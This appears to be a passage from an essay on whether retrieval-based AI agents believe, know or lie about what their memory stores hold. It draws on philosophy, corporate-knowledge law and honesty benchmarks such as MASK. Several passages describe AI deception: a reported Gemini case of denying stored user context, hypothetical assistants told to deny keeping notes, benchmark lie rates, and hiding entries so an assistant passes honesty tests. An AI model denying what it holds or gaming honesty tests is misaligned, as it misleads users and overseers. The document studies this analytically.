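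A shared store can also mix up the agents' roles. If it includes "I handle billing" and "I handle catering", any of the fifty agents might retrieve either line. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that retrieval can fragment an agent's identity by surfacing competing pieces of it. It adds that an agent may state its name, role, constraints and goals at different turns without having all of them active at once.

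### Remembering what another agent did

The first-person wording is a problem for logs too. If the billing agent retrieves the 3 March log, in which the catering agent suggested satay to Lee, it may well tell Lee, "I suggested satay." *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that any language model could receive another's conversation history and act as if it had been the model in that conversation.

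In 1970, the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker introduced the term "quasi-remember", which is useful for such cases. A person quasi-remembers an experience if they have an apparent memory of it that comes, in the right way, from an experience that someone really had, whether or not it was their own. Ordinary memory is then quasi-memory of one's own experience. Derek Parfit later imagined that Jane receives copies of some of Paul's memory traces and seems to remember Venice, where she has never been. If she knows about the copying, she can conclude that Paul saw what she seems to remember.

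Philosophers had used memory to try to explain what makes someone the same person over time. Critics objected that this was circular, since people can remember only their own experiences. Shoemaker wanted the term "quasi-memory" because it avoids this circularity by not assuming who had the experience.

Quasi-memory suits the billing agent well in one respect, since the agent can be right that an agent suggested satay to Lee and wrong only about which one. But quasi-memory drops only Martin and Deutscher's requirement that the person who remembers an event also observed it. It still requires a suitable causal link, so if reading a log is relearning, the billing agent doesn't quasi-remember the session either. And if language agents have no experiences, there was nothing for the agent to quasi-remember.

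Even when the catering agent reads its own log in June, it is in much the same position as the billing agent, because its model has no more trace of the March session than the billing agent's model has. The log is the catering agent's own because that agent ran the session, and the scaffold has to record this for anyone to rely on it. If the log were labelled "catering agent, 3 March", the billing agent could correctly say that a colleague suggested the satay.

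### When the copies disagree

In June the company opens an office in Cork and gives its new assistant a copy of the Dublin store. At first the two peanut notes have the same wording, produce the same answers and come from the same conversation. In July, Ortiz tells the Dublin office that a test found no allergy, and the assistant there corrects its note, but the Cork assistant still has the old one.

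Foster asks which of two such copies, the Dublin assistant or the Cork assistant, is the original agent. They can't both be, because they would then be the same agent, yet one now tells people that Ortiz is allergic and the other tells them he isn't. Choosing Dublin because its file is older isn't very convincing, since moving a store to a new computer often means copying it and deleting the old file, and few people would say that this destroys the agent.

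Parfit argued, in discussing similar puzzles about people, that one earlier person can be psychologically continuous with two later ones but can't be identical to both. Most claims about the note require only continuity. For example, we can say that both assistants inherited whatever belief there was in June, and that only the Dublin one has since revised it. The claim that the Cork assistant has believed in the allergy since March requires identity, and it is doubtful because there was no Cork assistant before June.

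### Can interpretation make a store part of an agent?

Foster also distinguishes an agent's memory from the state of an ordinary computer process. He proposes that memory is state interpreted as part of the agent's continuing identity, which includes its beliefs, experience, commitments and goals. If he is right, the peanut note could belong to the assistant because someone or something interprets it as part of the assistant's identity.

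The model can interpret the note only when it reads it, so this doesn't help with the weeks when the note goes unread. Developers and users can interpret the whole store at any time, but they may disagree about which of the fifty agents it belongs to. Foster's definition also leads to a circle like the one Shoemaker tried to avoid. It makes memory part of what an agent is, so the agent's identity can't be used to settle which memory belongs to it. The Dublin and Cork assistants could both treat the March notes as their own past, and nothing in the notes would favour either claim.

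Interpretation works better for commitments. If the old assistant promised Ortiz a lunch in August, the company can decide which office will provide it. Foster's interest in identity is largely practical, because he connects it with accountability, commitment and trust. He lists principled approaches to identity among the long-term problems that nobody yet understands well.

Interpretation is more useful for attributing beliefs if evidence can prove it wrong, as in Dennett's version. By that standard, the satay order is evidence against the Cork assistant's note, just as it was against the original.

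## What does the law say an organisation knows when the fact is only in its files?

If Ortiz eats the satay and sues, the defendant will be the company, which stays the same legal person when it upgrades the model or opens an office in Cork. The court therefore won't have to work out which model, session or copy of the store held the belief that he was allergic, but it may have to decide whether the company knew about the allergy. Lawyers have long needed rules for deciding what a company knows, and some of them cover facts in a file that nobody opened.

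### An employee's knowledge and the company's

FAU's *Aktien- und GmbH-Recht* (2026), a German lecture on company law, begins with the point that a company can have rights and duties but, unlike a human being, can't act by itself. People have to act for it, and usually they have to know things for it too. When courts impute an employee's knowledge to a company, they treat the company as knowing what the employee knows, even if the employee never told anyone else.

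The standard American statement of the rule is section 5.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. An "agent" here is a person or organisation, such as a company's employee, that acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. In deciding a principal's legal position towards an outsider, a court imputes to the principal what the agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties. The rule has exceptions for agents who act against the principal and for agents who owe someone else a duty to keep the fact secret.

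Lee plans client lunches for the company and knows about the peanut allergy, so the company knows too, whatever is in the assistant's store. If the only employee who knew were a payroll clerk who had heard about it at a party, the company probably wouldn't count as knowing, because clients' diets have nothing to do with payroll.

The exception for hostile agents is narrow. *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013) describes it as covering knowledge that an agent acquires while acting entirely against the principal's interests. An employee who is stealing from the catering account knows that money is missing, but it would be perverse to treat the company as knowing it because the thief does.

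Scholars have given two reasons for imputing knowledge. One is that employees usually pass on what matters, so a court can assume that a particular employee did, and the outsider doesn't have to prove what people said inside the company. The other concerns who should bear the risk. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* gives the second reason, arguing that agency law stops principals from using agents to escape the consequences of their choices. Courts generally impute the knowledge even when everyone accepts that the employee told nobody. The first reason doesn't apply in that case, which suggests that courts care more about who should bear the risk than about the chance that the message got through.

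A court must decide that an agent knows a fact before it can impute that knowledge. DeMott (2003) treats the question of when an agent counts as knowing a fact as one of the basics of the doctrine. This is easy to decide in Lee's case. But suppose Ortiz had told only the assistant about the allergy, by typing it into a booking chat, and no employee ever read the message. If the assistant were legally an agent, the court would have to decide whether it knew about the allergy, which is the same question the philosophers face.

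American law has mostly avoided this question. Kleinberger (2011) says in a textbook on agency that a machine or computer program can't be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. A language agent is therefore not a legal agent, so a court can't directly use section 5.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency to impute the contents of its store to the company.

### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and wilful blindness

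Courts also distinguish several ways of knowing. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) set them out in *Quoine v B2C2*, a case about cryptocurrency trades made by computer programs.

A person has actual knowledge of a fact if they really know it. Few people admit to knowing something that would lose them a case, so judges usually infer actual knowledge from the circumstances, including what a reasonable person in the same position would have known. A person has constructive knowledge of a fact if a reasonable person in their position would have known it. The court then treats them as if they knew, even if they didn't.

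Wilful blindness means shutting one's eyes to the obvious. The court also called it "Nelsonian knowledge", after the admiral who is said to have put a telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing a signal. Wilful blindness counts as actual knowledge because otherwise people could protect themselves by taking care not to find out.

A court imputes knowledge when it treats one person as knowing what another knows. Constructive knowledge is what a court treats someone as knowing because they had reason to know it, even if they didn't. A court can apply both at once by treating a company as knowing what its employee had reason to know but didn't.

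If Ortiz told only the assistant about the allergy, constructive knowledge seems to be the only kind that fits the satay order. A court could well find that a reasonable company would have known about the allergy, since it had the fact in writing. No human at the company actually knew. The assistant wasn't wilfully blind either, because its context window contained no hint of danger. A manager who had seen two bad lunch orders and turned off the search logs to avoid finding a third would be a much better candidate for wilful blindness.

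### Adding together what different people know

Sometimes no single employee knows all the relevant facts. *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals case in the First Circuit, concerned a bank that had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 within 15 days. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and received a single sum of cash above that amount. The bank filed no reports until it received a grand jury subpoena. A jury convicted it of 31 violations.

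The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this let the jury convict it merely for having a poor communications network. The First Circuit upheld the instruction. It reasoned that large companies divide up both work and knowledge, and that a company can't plead innocence on the grounds that no single employee had all the information and understood its importance.

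The evidence against the bank didn't depend much on combining what different employees knew. Two head tellers knew both how McDonough made his withdrawals and what the bank was required to file. A former teller testified that one of them had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". The employees' combined knowledge also wasn't enough to convict the bank, because the prosecution had to prove that the bank acted wilfully, either through an employee or through flagrant indifference as an organisation.

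Still, the principle contrasts with the idea that beliefs must be able to combine. Suppose the catering agent's notes include Ortiz's peanut allergy and the purchasing agent's notes include the ingredients of satay sauce, and no search ever returns both. For a philosopher who takes integration seriously, this counts against saying that anyone believes satay is dangerous for Ortiz. On the trial judge's approach, if two employees each held one of these facts, the court would add them together and treat the company as knowing both, precisely because nobody in the company had combined them.

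Later courts have been more reluctant to pool employees' knowledge, especially where a law punishes dishonesty. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case of a contractor accused of knowingly making false claims for government money. The trial judge had let the jury pool what different employees knew. The appeals court set aside the verdict on those claims, because pooling made the company liable for a loose form of constructive knowledge that the statute didn't cover. That seems right for an accusation of lying, because two employees who each know one harmless fact haven't deceived anybody, even if the two facts together show that a claim was false.

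### Meridian and the purpose of a rule

English courts used to look for a company's "directing mind and will", usually someone near the top, and treat that person's knowledge as the company's. The Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court of appeal, loosened this approach in a New Zealand case, *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995).

Meridian managed investments. Koo, its chief investment officer, and Ng, a senior portfolio manager, improperly used funds it managed to finance a takeover of a New Zealand company, as part of a scheme to get at the company's cash. This briefly made Meridian a substantial shareholder, and New Zealand law required it to give notice as soon as it knew that it was one. Meridian's board and managing director did not know what Koo and Ng had done. The lower court held that Meridian knew because Koo was its directing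 mind.

The Privy Council agreed with the result but thought it didn't matter whether Koo fitted that description. Lord Hoffmann, giving the judgment in *Meridian*, said there is "no such thing as the company as such", only the rules that apply to it. A company's constitution and ordinary agency law can settle most questions about it. Where those would defeat the purpose of a particular law, a court has to work out whose knowledge that law was meant to count. The notice requirement was meant to tell the market quickly who was buying, so the knowledge that counted was that of whoever had acquired the shares with the company's authority. Counting only the board's knowledge would have given companies a reason to keep their boards inattentive.

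The answer could be different under a different law. Lord Hoffmann gave the example of a lorry driver who kills someone by driving recklessly. The company authorised him to drive, but it doesn't follow that the company is guilty of manslaughter.

By this approach, whether the company knew that Ortiz was allergic depends on which law is at issue. Under a law meant to protect people from unsafe food, a court might well treat what is known by whoever chooses the food as the company's knowledge. If the company has handed that job to software, the court might have to count the software's records or let the law fail in its purpose. For a crime that requires intent, a court would probably want a human being who knew.

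This resembles saying that the assistant believes in the allergy for some purposes and not others, but the purposes are different. Elga and Rayo's access tables vary with what the agent is doing, whereas the answer in *Meridian* depends on what the legislators were trying to achieve. Two courts applying different laws could therefore reach opposite answers about what the same company knew at the same time.

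### The German rule on files

German courts have dealt most directly with facts that are only in the files. The leading decision, by the Federal Court of Justice on 2 February 1996 (V ZR 239/94), arose from a sale of land. The court's starting point was that people who deal with an organisation should be neither worse nor better off than people who deal with an individual. A private seller has one memory. An organisation spreads its memory over many employees and filing cabinets, and a buyer shouldn't lose out because of that. So an organisation has a duty to organise its information, and the court imputes to it what it would have known if it had done so properly. Three questions determine what that includes:

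- Should the organisation have recorded the fact? It should if, when the information came in, it was likely enough to matter legally later on. A court doesn't judge this with hindsight.
- Should the fact still have been available? The more important it recognisably was, the longer the organisation had to keep it within reach.
- Was there an occasion to look? The transaction must have given the people handling it a reason to check, and checking must have been reasonable in the circumstances.

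The court also limited imputed knowledge to information that the organisation had both a real possibility of getting and a reason to get, because imputed knowledge must not become a fiction that burdens organisations far beyond what any person could manage.

The table applies the rule to the peanut note, assuming that Ortiz told only the assistant, in March, and that both requests come in June. No court has ruled on such a case, so the last row is a guess.

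| | "Does Ortiz have any allergies?" | "Order satay for the lunch with Ortiz" |
|---|---|---|
| Should the company have recorded it? | Yes, because it regularly feeds its clients | Yes, for the same reason |
| Should it still be available? | Yes, because allergies tend to last and can be dangerous | Yes, for the same reason |
| Was there an occasion to look? | Yes, someone asked | Probably, because the company was choosing food for a client |
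| Did the search return the note? | Yes | No |
| Does the company count as knowing? | Yes | Probably |

The fourth row doesn't affect the last one, because under the German rule the company can't use a poor search as an excuse. It couldn't blame a scoring rule like Smallville's either, because a serious allergy should stay retrievable for much longer than a few weeks, whether or not anyone has asked about it.

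The answer is only "probably" because the third question is open to argument. The company had reasons to search, since satay is well known for its peanut sauce, the company had invited clients to tell the assistant about their needs, and a search takes a fraction of a second. It could still reply that nobody checks a guest's medical history before ordering lunch. If the order had been for stationery, the company would have had no reason to search, and it wouldn't count as knowing about the allergy when it placed the order.

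Asking the same question deals with both the archive of a million old pages and the explosion of knowledge. Under the German rule, even if the company has had the freezer's warranty on file for years, it counts as knowing the terms only when it has a reason to look them up, such as the freezer breaking down. It never counts in law as knowing all 20 million facts at once.

One could also write an access table for the company, but it would list what a reasonable search would have found rather than what the agent can use. To fill it in, the company would need a rough idea of which subjects its files cover, similar to the directory in Wegner's theory of transactive memory.

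### Does a legal finding of knowledge show belief?

A judgment that the company knew about the allergy would not show that the assistant had believed in it all along. Some changes to the example show why. The middle column gives the likely result under the German rule.

| What happened | Does the company count as knowing? | What the assistant's store contains |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant saved the note, and the search misses it when someone orders satay | Probably | The note |
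| The assistant saved the note, and someone orders stationery | No | The note |
| Ortiz mentioned the allergy, the assistant saved nothing, and someone orders satay | Probably | Nothing about the allergy |
| The assistant saved the note, someone deleted it a week later, and someone orders satay | Probably | Nothing about the allergy |

The store is the same in the first two cases, but what the company knows is different. In the last two, the company counts as knowing about the allergy even though the assistant has no record of it, and no theory of belief discussed so far would imply that the assistant believes it. The legal result depends on what the company ought to have been aware of, and the note is neither necessary nor sufficient for the company to count as knowing.

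American law gives similar results in other ways. Under the Restatement, a company does not count as knowing something its employee learned under a duty of secrecy to someone else, even though the employee knows it. Section 5.03 applies only to the principal's legal relations with a third party and was never meant to describe anyone's mind.

These rules also have to discourage bad behaviour, which a theory of belief doesn't have to do. If a company were responsible only for the notes its software retrieved, it would be safer with a worse search tool, just as Meridian's board would have gained by not paying attention. If it were responsible for every note in its store, it would have a reason to keep fewer notes. The German court avoids both results by treating the company as knowing what it should have recorded, whether or not it did.

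Everyday talk about knowledge is partly about blame too, as a defender of the assistant's beliefs could point out, but it still separates knowing from being at fault for not knowing. When Dana orders the satay, a colleague may say, "But you knew!" because she heard about the allergy in March and can still recall it with a hint. If the message had never reached her, he would say, "You should have known." The German Civil Code also distinguishes knowing something from being ignorant of it through negligence. The rule on files treats such negligent ignorance as knowledge. That may be a sensible way to protect a buyer, but it makes the word "know" a poor guide to what anyone believed.

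The German rule is more useful as a standard for retrieval. A belief should usually come up when the agent's goals make it useful, but nobody has said precisely when that is. Judges have had to decide in real disputes whether there was an occasion to look, and a developer could ask the same question about each kind of task an assistant performs. An assistant that searched for dietary needs before every food order would meet its owner's legal duty and also come closer to believing what its notes say.

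### What a program's owner knows

*Quoine v B2C2* was about contracts that no human had decided to make. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency platform through a program written by a Mr Boonen. He had set it to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate, whenever the platform had few or no other orders to base a price on. In April 2017, after Quoine had failed to update some critical systems, the platform automatically closed out other customers' positions and bought ether for them at roughly that price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

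Quoine argued that the buyers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 knew it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until after they had happened. The Singapore Court of Appeal noted a danger that two academic critics of the lower court's decision had pointed out. If the law looked only for a human who knew about the mistake when the contract was made, anyone who traded by program would be immune, however obvious the other side's error.

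The majority looked instead at the programmer. They described both programs as deterministic (the same input always gives the same output), so a court can infer what the programmer had in mind from what the program did. The relevant period runs from the writing of the program until the contract, because the programmer, or whoever runs the program, might learn of a mistake after it is written and let the program go on exploiting it. The critics had also said that it was unrealistic to credit a programmer with knowledge of a future mistake. The court answered that he needn't foresee the details. It would ask whether, when he wrote the program, he knew or ought to have known that only a mistaken person would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that.

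Boonen had no such knowledge. The majority also held that the buyers were mistaken about how the platform would work, not about any term of the contract, so Quoine lost on that ground too. Lord Mance dissented, and thought a court could set the trades aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have found it obvious that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's method works poorly for the office assistant. Its programmers chose how many notes to retrieve and how to rank them, but they had never heard of Ortiz, who mentioned his allergy long after they had finished. They may well work for another company that sells the same software to thousands of customers. A language model can also reply differently to the same request, and no programmer wrote a rule that sends satay to Ortiz. Tracing the order back to a programmer's state of mind would show, at most, a general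 awareness that similarity searches sometimes miss things.

Lord Mance's approach is easier to apply to an AI agent, because a court can ask what a reasonable person would have realised without finding anyone who realised it. The answer would depend largely on what that person is assumed to have read. A reasonable person who had read only the three retrieved notes might order the satay, perhaps after wondering about allergies, but one who had read the whole store would not.

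German law has other ways to attribute knowledge to the company. Linke (2021), in a book on imputing knowledge when organisations use autonomous systems, covers two of them before discussing the systems themselves. The first is section 166 of the Civil Code, under which a representative's knowledge counts in place of the principal's. Lawyers have extended it by analogy to people who receive information for someone else but have no power to make contracts for them. To apply it to the assistant, a court would have to say, or at least pretend, that software can know something. The second is the duty to organise knowledge, which the 1996 decision helped to establish. Under this duty, a court could treat the store like a filing cabinet, without deciding whether the assistant knows anything.

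The filing cabinet seems the better analogy for a court to use. It puts the duty on the company that deploys the agent, and that company decides which store to connect and can require a check before food orders. The analogy also applies in the same way if the company changes the AI model or has fifty agents share one store.

But a store differs from a cabinet in ways that would affect the third question. The German court did not want to demand more than people could manage, and a clerk might need an afternoon to go through old correspondence. An assistant can search before every order with almost no effort, so its owner would struggle to argue that looking was too much trouble. The owner could more plausibly say that the assistant did look, as it did before the satay order, but the search missed the note. A court would then want to know whether anyone had tested the search on orders for food,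 or only on questions about allergies.

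## Is an agent lying, mistaken or negligent when it denies what its store contains?

The day before the lunch, the satay restaurant messages the office assistant: "Confirming satay for tomorrow. Any special requests?" The scaffold searches the store with those words and returns the appointment, the delivery times and the catering account, but not the note about Ortiz's peanut allergy, which has been there since March. The assistant replies, "No special requests, and nobody has any allergies." The company's own records contradict this reply, and Ortiz might well call it a lie. Whether he would be right depends on what lying is, and perhaps on whether the assistant believed the note even though it had not been retrieved.

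### What counts as a lie

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it is true. The statement doesn't have to be false. By this definition, a prisoner in Sartre's story *The Wall* lies when he tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be there.

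Keeping quiet isn't lying, because a lie requires a statement. If the assistant had confirmed the order without mentioning allergies, it couldn't have lied about them. Misleading someone with a true statement isn't lying either. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true, but it misleads John because she went on a date with Valentino last night.

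Philosophers disagree most about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Suppose a witness gives false testimony because he is afraid of the defendant, and doesn't expect or want anyone to believe it. Those who think lying requires no such intention say he is lying. Some philosophers also loosen the requirement that the speaker believe the statement is false. Thomas Carson holds that it is enough if the speaker doesn't believe it is true, and Seana Shiffrin holds that people lie when they have no view about a claim but assert it without qualification.

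An AI system's intentions are at least as hard to establish as its beliefs, so *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines an AI "lie" without mentioning either. Under its definition, a lie is a false statement that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards making it true. A sales agent trained only to close deals could lie in this sense even if it had no beliefs. The assistant's reply to the restaurant wouldn't count unless its training had rewarded quick, reassuring answers whether or not they were true.

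### Four denials

In the restaurant case, the model never saw the note. If the note is a standing belief of the whole system, the assistant has contradicted something it believes. It still hasn't lied by the traditional definition, which requires an intention to deceive, because nothing in its context window gave it anything to hide. People who drop that requirement must find another reason to say it hasn't lied. Suppose Dana had told the restaurant the same thing and then said, "Oh no, Ortiz." She would have contradicted what she believed, but nobody would say she had lied. So lying must require that the belief be in the speaker's mind at the time, or at least that it influence what they choose to say, and an unread note meets neither condition.

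Suppose the scaffold does retrieve the peanut note, and the assistant still replies that nobody has any allergies. The model may have made a mistake, either by overlooking the line in a long input or by giving more weight to a newer note reporting that the allergy had gone. But it might instead have produced the false reassurance because a colleague had told the assistant to get the order through without any fuss. If language models can have beliefs and intentions, that reply is a good candidate for a lie. What the assistant believed in May doesn't matter, because the note is in the model's input when it replies.

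An agent may also follow an instruction to deny that it has a memory. Suppose the company's instructions to the model read, "You keep notes on clients. Never tell them so." Ortiz asks whether the assistant keeps notes about him, and it says no. The information that makes this answer false is in the context window, so the status of unread notes doesn't matter, but the assistant's intention does. It could be described as intending Ortiz to believe there are no notes, or as intending only to follow its instructions, like the frightened witness. If it intends only to follow its instructions, then only those who think lying requires no intention to deceive would call its answer a lie.

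The company might defend the answer as a polite formula, like a servant telling an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home". By the traditional definition, the servant isn't lying if he expects the visitor to understand that it is a bad time to call. But clients have no such understanding with office software, and "I can't discuss that" would have been polite and true.

If the instructions say only "Tell clients that you have no memory", and the scaffold has loaded no notes, the model may have no reason to doubt this claim. Evans and colleagues compare this to a spokesperson who believes a statement that others at her company know is false. The company has arguably lied, even though she hasn't.

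Finally, suppose Ortiz falls ill at the lunch, and a nurse asks the assistant about his medical history. The assistant searches the store for "medical", finds nothing, and answers, "There is no record." Its evidence supports only "I searched for 'medical' and found no record." Someone can think the assistant believes Ortiz has the allergy without thinking it believes there is a record. Dana could believe he has the allergy and correctly say that nobody had written it down. The assistant overstated its evidence, which was a mistake if it thought one search was enough, but a lie by Shiffrin's standard if it had no view about that.

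The table gives the verdicts under three views of the unread note, assuming that the assistant can have beliefs and intentions. If it can't, none of the four cases is a lie by the traditional definition.

| Denial | The unread note is a standing belief | The assistant is in between | The unread note is not a belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the note | A slip, like Dana's | Something between a slip and ignorance | Ignorance |
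| The note was in view | A lie or a misreading | The same | The same |
| The instructions were to deny having notes | A lie on some definitions | The same | The same |
| One search found nothing, and the assistant said "There is no record" | An overstatement | The same | The same |

The theory of belief changes only the first row, and there it decides what kind of error the assistant made, not whether it lied.

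### A reported case

Well-documented cases of assistants denying what they have stored are hard to find. The closest case involves Google's Gemini in late 2025. *Developer Discovers Google Gemini Accessing Personal Context Data* describes how JakaJancar asked Gemini a basic programming question and got an answer mentioning that he had used a tool called Alembic before. When he asked about this, Gemini at first denied having access to personal information. He then opened the display of the model's reasoning, which, according to a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, included the line "I cannot divulge the source of my knowledge or confirm/deny its existence."

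The feature was public knowledge. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how to find it in the settings, and TechRadar's *Gemini is about to remember everything, unless you tell it not to* had reported that it was on by default. JakaJancar wrote in the discussion that he was accusing Gemini, not Google, of covering something up in that conversation. Others suggested that there was a bug, or that the model had too broadly applied an instruction not to mention stored details unless the user raised them. They also pointed out that the displayed reasoning is itself generated text and may not show why the model answered as it did.

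This is one user's account of one conversation, so it can't show how often such denials happen. If the account is accurate, the detail about Alembic was in the model's context window, because the first answer used it. The model would then have denied information in its context, perhaps under instruction, which is closer to lying than the reply to the restaurant was. A badly worded instruction would also explain the denial, and much of the fault would then lie with whoever wrote the instruction.

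### Testing honesty apart from accuracy

Many tests that developers have used to measure honesty instead measure whether a model's answers are correct. A model that learns more facts will score better on them even if it is just as willing to say things it believes to be false. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to measure honesty separately, using about 1,500 examples. Each one pressures the model to make a false statement, for instance in a press release, and also asks about the same fact neutrally.

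The researchers ask the neutral question three times. For yes-or-no claims, they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief, B. They then compare B with what the model states under pressure, S, and with the truth, T. The model lies if S differs from B, and it is inaccurate if B differs from T. If the neutral answers conflict, the researchers record "no belief" and don't count a lie. They don't count evasive answers as lies either, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect honesty score.

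Of the ten models with listed lie rates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63.0%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). All of these models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the results show that a model can be more accurate without being more honest.

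As a check, Ren and colleagues tried to remove the pressure after each answer and asked GPT-4o whether what it had said was true. Its replies matched the researchers' labels 83.6% of the time, which is decent support for the method, at least for facts the model learned in training.

In one of the benchmark's categories, the instructions privately give the model some facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that these examples include no neutral question because the facts are already in the context. The same design would suit a test of the assistant with the peanut note in its context, but a model can overlook such a note, and the test would then record the oversight as a lie.

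### Why a direct question can miss the entry

The method is less suitable for a retrieval store, because the neutral question also affects what the search returns. To measure the assistant's belief about Ortiz, a tester asks, "Does Ortiz have any allergies?" The search returns the peanut note, so B is "yes". The tester then has the restaurant send its message, the search misses the note, and the assistant says that nobody has any allergies. S differs from B, so the test counts the answer as a lie, even though the model did not have the note when it answered.

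The test can also make the opposite error and miss a lie. The second assistant has notes on lunch orders that list safe dishes for Ortiz, but it tells a paramedic that it has no record of an allergy. Suppose one of those notes reads "Lunch for Ortiz: noodles or salad, no peanuts, he reacts badly". A direct question about allergies might not retrieve this note, and the test would then record that the assistant believes Ortiz has no allergies, or that it has no belief about them. If the assistant later has the note in view and tells a caterer that Ortiz can eat anything, the test counts this as honest because it matches the answer to the direct question. Indirect questions about lunch might retrieve the note, but the test would then count the conflicting answers as "no belief" and still not record a lie.

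Asking the assistant afterwards whether it told the truth has the same weakness. The follow-up question might trigger the first retrieval of the peanut note, and the assistant would then say it had lied when it hadn't.

A tester can avoid most of this by checking the search log. Suppose two assistants each deny the allergy in 10 of 100 conversations. The first had the note in view all 100 times, so it needs better training or better instructions. The second had the note in view 90 times and reported it correctly each time. It denied the allergy only in the 10 conversations where the search missed the note, so it needs a better search. The tester should also ask the neutral question with the same retrieved text in the window, so that only the pressure changes.

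### Blame for forgetting

Even if the reply to the restaurant wasn't a lie, it may have been careless. People blame one another for forgetting, even though nobody decides to forget. If Dana told the restaurant that nobody had any allergies, her manager could reasonably be angry.

One explanation of why Dana is at fault is that she failed earlier. Perhaps she knew in March that she was bad at remembering such things and still didn't add the allergy to the client's booking details. Another is that she had the information, faced a question that should have brought it to mind, was able to remember, and fell short of what her colleagues could fairly expect. The second explanation accounts for why we blame people who took every precaution and then forgot, but it can seem harsh, since Dana couldn't have chosen at that moment to think of something that hadn't occurred to her.

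The assistant did write the allergy down, so the people who designed its search are probably responsible for any earlier failure. The other explanation depends on what the assistant could do. If retrieval was automatic, the scaffold did the searching and the model had no chance to do better. If the assistant had a search tool, it could have looked up the guests before making a claim about their allergies. If it usually does so, its failure this time is more like Dana's.

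Strictly speaking, the assistant can have forgotten the allergy only if it once knew about it. The temporary worker who never opened Ortiz's folder hasn't forgotten anything. But if a colleague has told him that the folders list dietary needs, and he tells the restaurant without looking that there are none, he is at fault too. So someone who denies that the unread note is a belief can still call the assistant's reply careless, because it failed to check.

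### Falsehoods that a system should have avoided

Evans and colleagues propose a standard that can be applied without settling what a system believes. They want AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Whether a statement meets this definition depends on the information the system had access to, how well AI systems of the time can understand the subject, and how much certainty the subject requires, regardless of why the system made the statement.

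They include all information a system "could easily access", which would usually cover a note in its own store. If the developer or owner should have given the system some information but didn't, they suggest holding that person responsible as if the system had "knowingly" said something false. This is close to the German rule on files, which also depends on what information an organisation should have had available.

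Another reason they prefer this standard to a test of honesty is that a system that gains from saying something false can pass an honesty test by coming to believe it. A retrieval store makes this easier. A company could leave embarrassing entries where the search rarely finds them. Its assistant would then deny the entries and still pass the test, because nothing in its context window contradicted the denial. A standard based on what the assistant could have found would catch this.

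Evans and colleagues suggest judging whether a statement was negligent by putting other systems built for similar purposes in the same situation. If nearly all of them would have told the restaurant about the peanuts, or said that they weren't sure, the assistant's reply was negligent. They would not excuse a system for being weaker than its rivals, since that would reward companies for deploying weak ones. But if every assistant on the market used the same kind of similarity search, they might all miss the note, and the comparison would excuse them all. Evans and colleagues anticipate this kind of problem and suggest that the evaluators could build their own system for comparison.

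The standard is lenient toward cautious statements. "I found no record under 'medical'" is true, and it gives the nurse a reason to keep looking. Evans and colleagues point out that outsiders usually have only indirect evidence for a system's claims about itself, such as why it said something. A claim about a search, however, is easy to check if the scaffold keeps a log.

If an assistant hedged every answer, people would tire of the hedges and soon stop reading them. The assistant would do better to search well enough to justify a plain answer, at least on questions that matter.

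### How much searching is enough?

How far an empty search supports "there is no record" depends on how often the search finds records that do exist. Let p be the share of clients with an allergy on file, and r the chance that the search finds such a note when there is one. After a search finds nothing, the chance that there is a note anyway is

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

Suppose 5% of clients have an allergy on file. If the search finds 90% of such notes, an empty result leaves a 0.5% chance that the client has one. If it finds only half, the chance is 2.6%. With the values used earlier, satay was the better choice only if the chance of an allergy was below about 1.3%. So if every allergy is on file, the search has to find roughly three-quarters of the notes before an empty result justifies ordering satay, and more before a nurse can rely on it.

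The model can't work out r from a single empty result, but the developer or the company can measure it. They could put 100 allergy notes in a test store, send the assistant ordinary catering messages that don't mention allergies, and count how many of the notes it finds. Without such a test, nobody knows how far to trust this assistant when it reports "no record".

Searching again helps only if the new search finds notes that the first one missed, and a slightly reworded search will tend to miss the same ones. For the restaurant's message, a reasonable search would look up the dietary needs of each guest named in the appointment. For the nurse, the assistant should read every note on Ortiz, which would take very little time. Reading a million archived pages before a routine reply would be too much to expect, and the assistant could fairly say which part it had searched.

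### Who is at fault?

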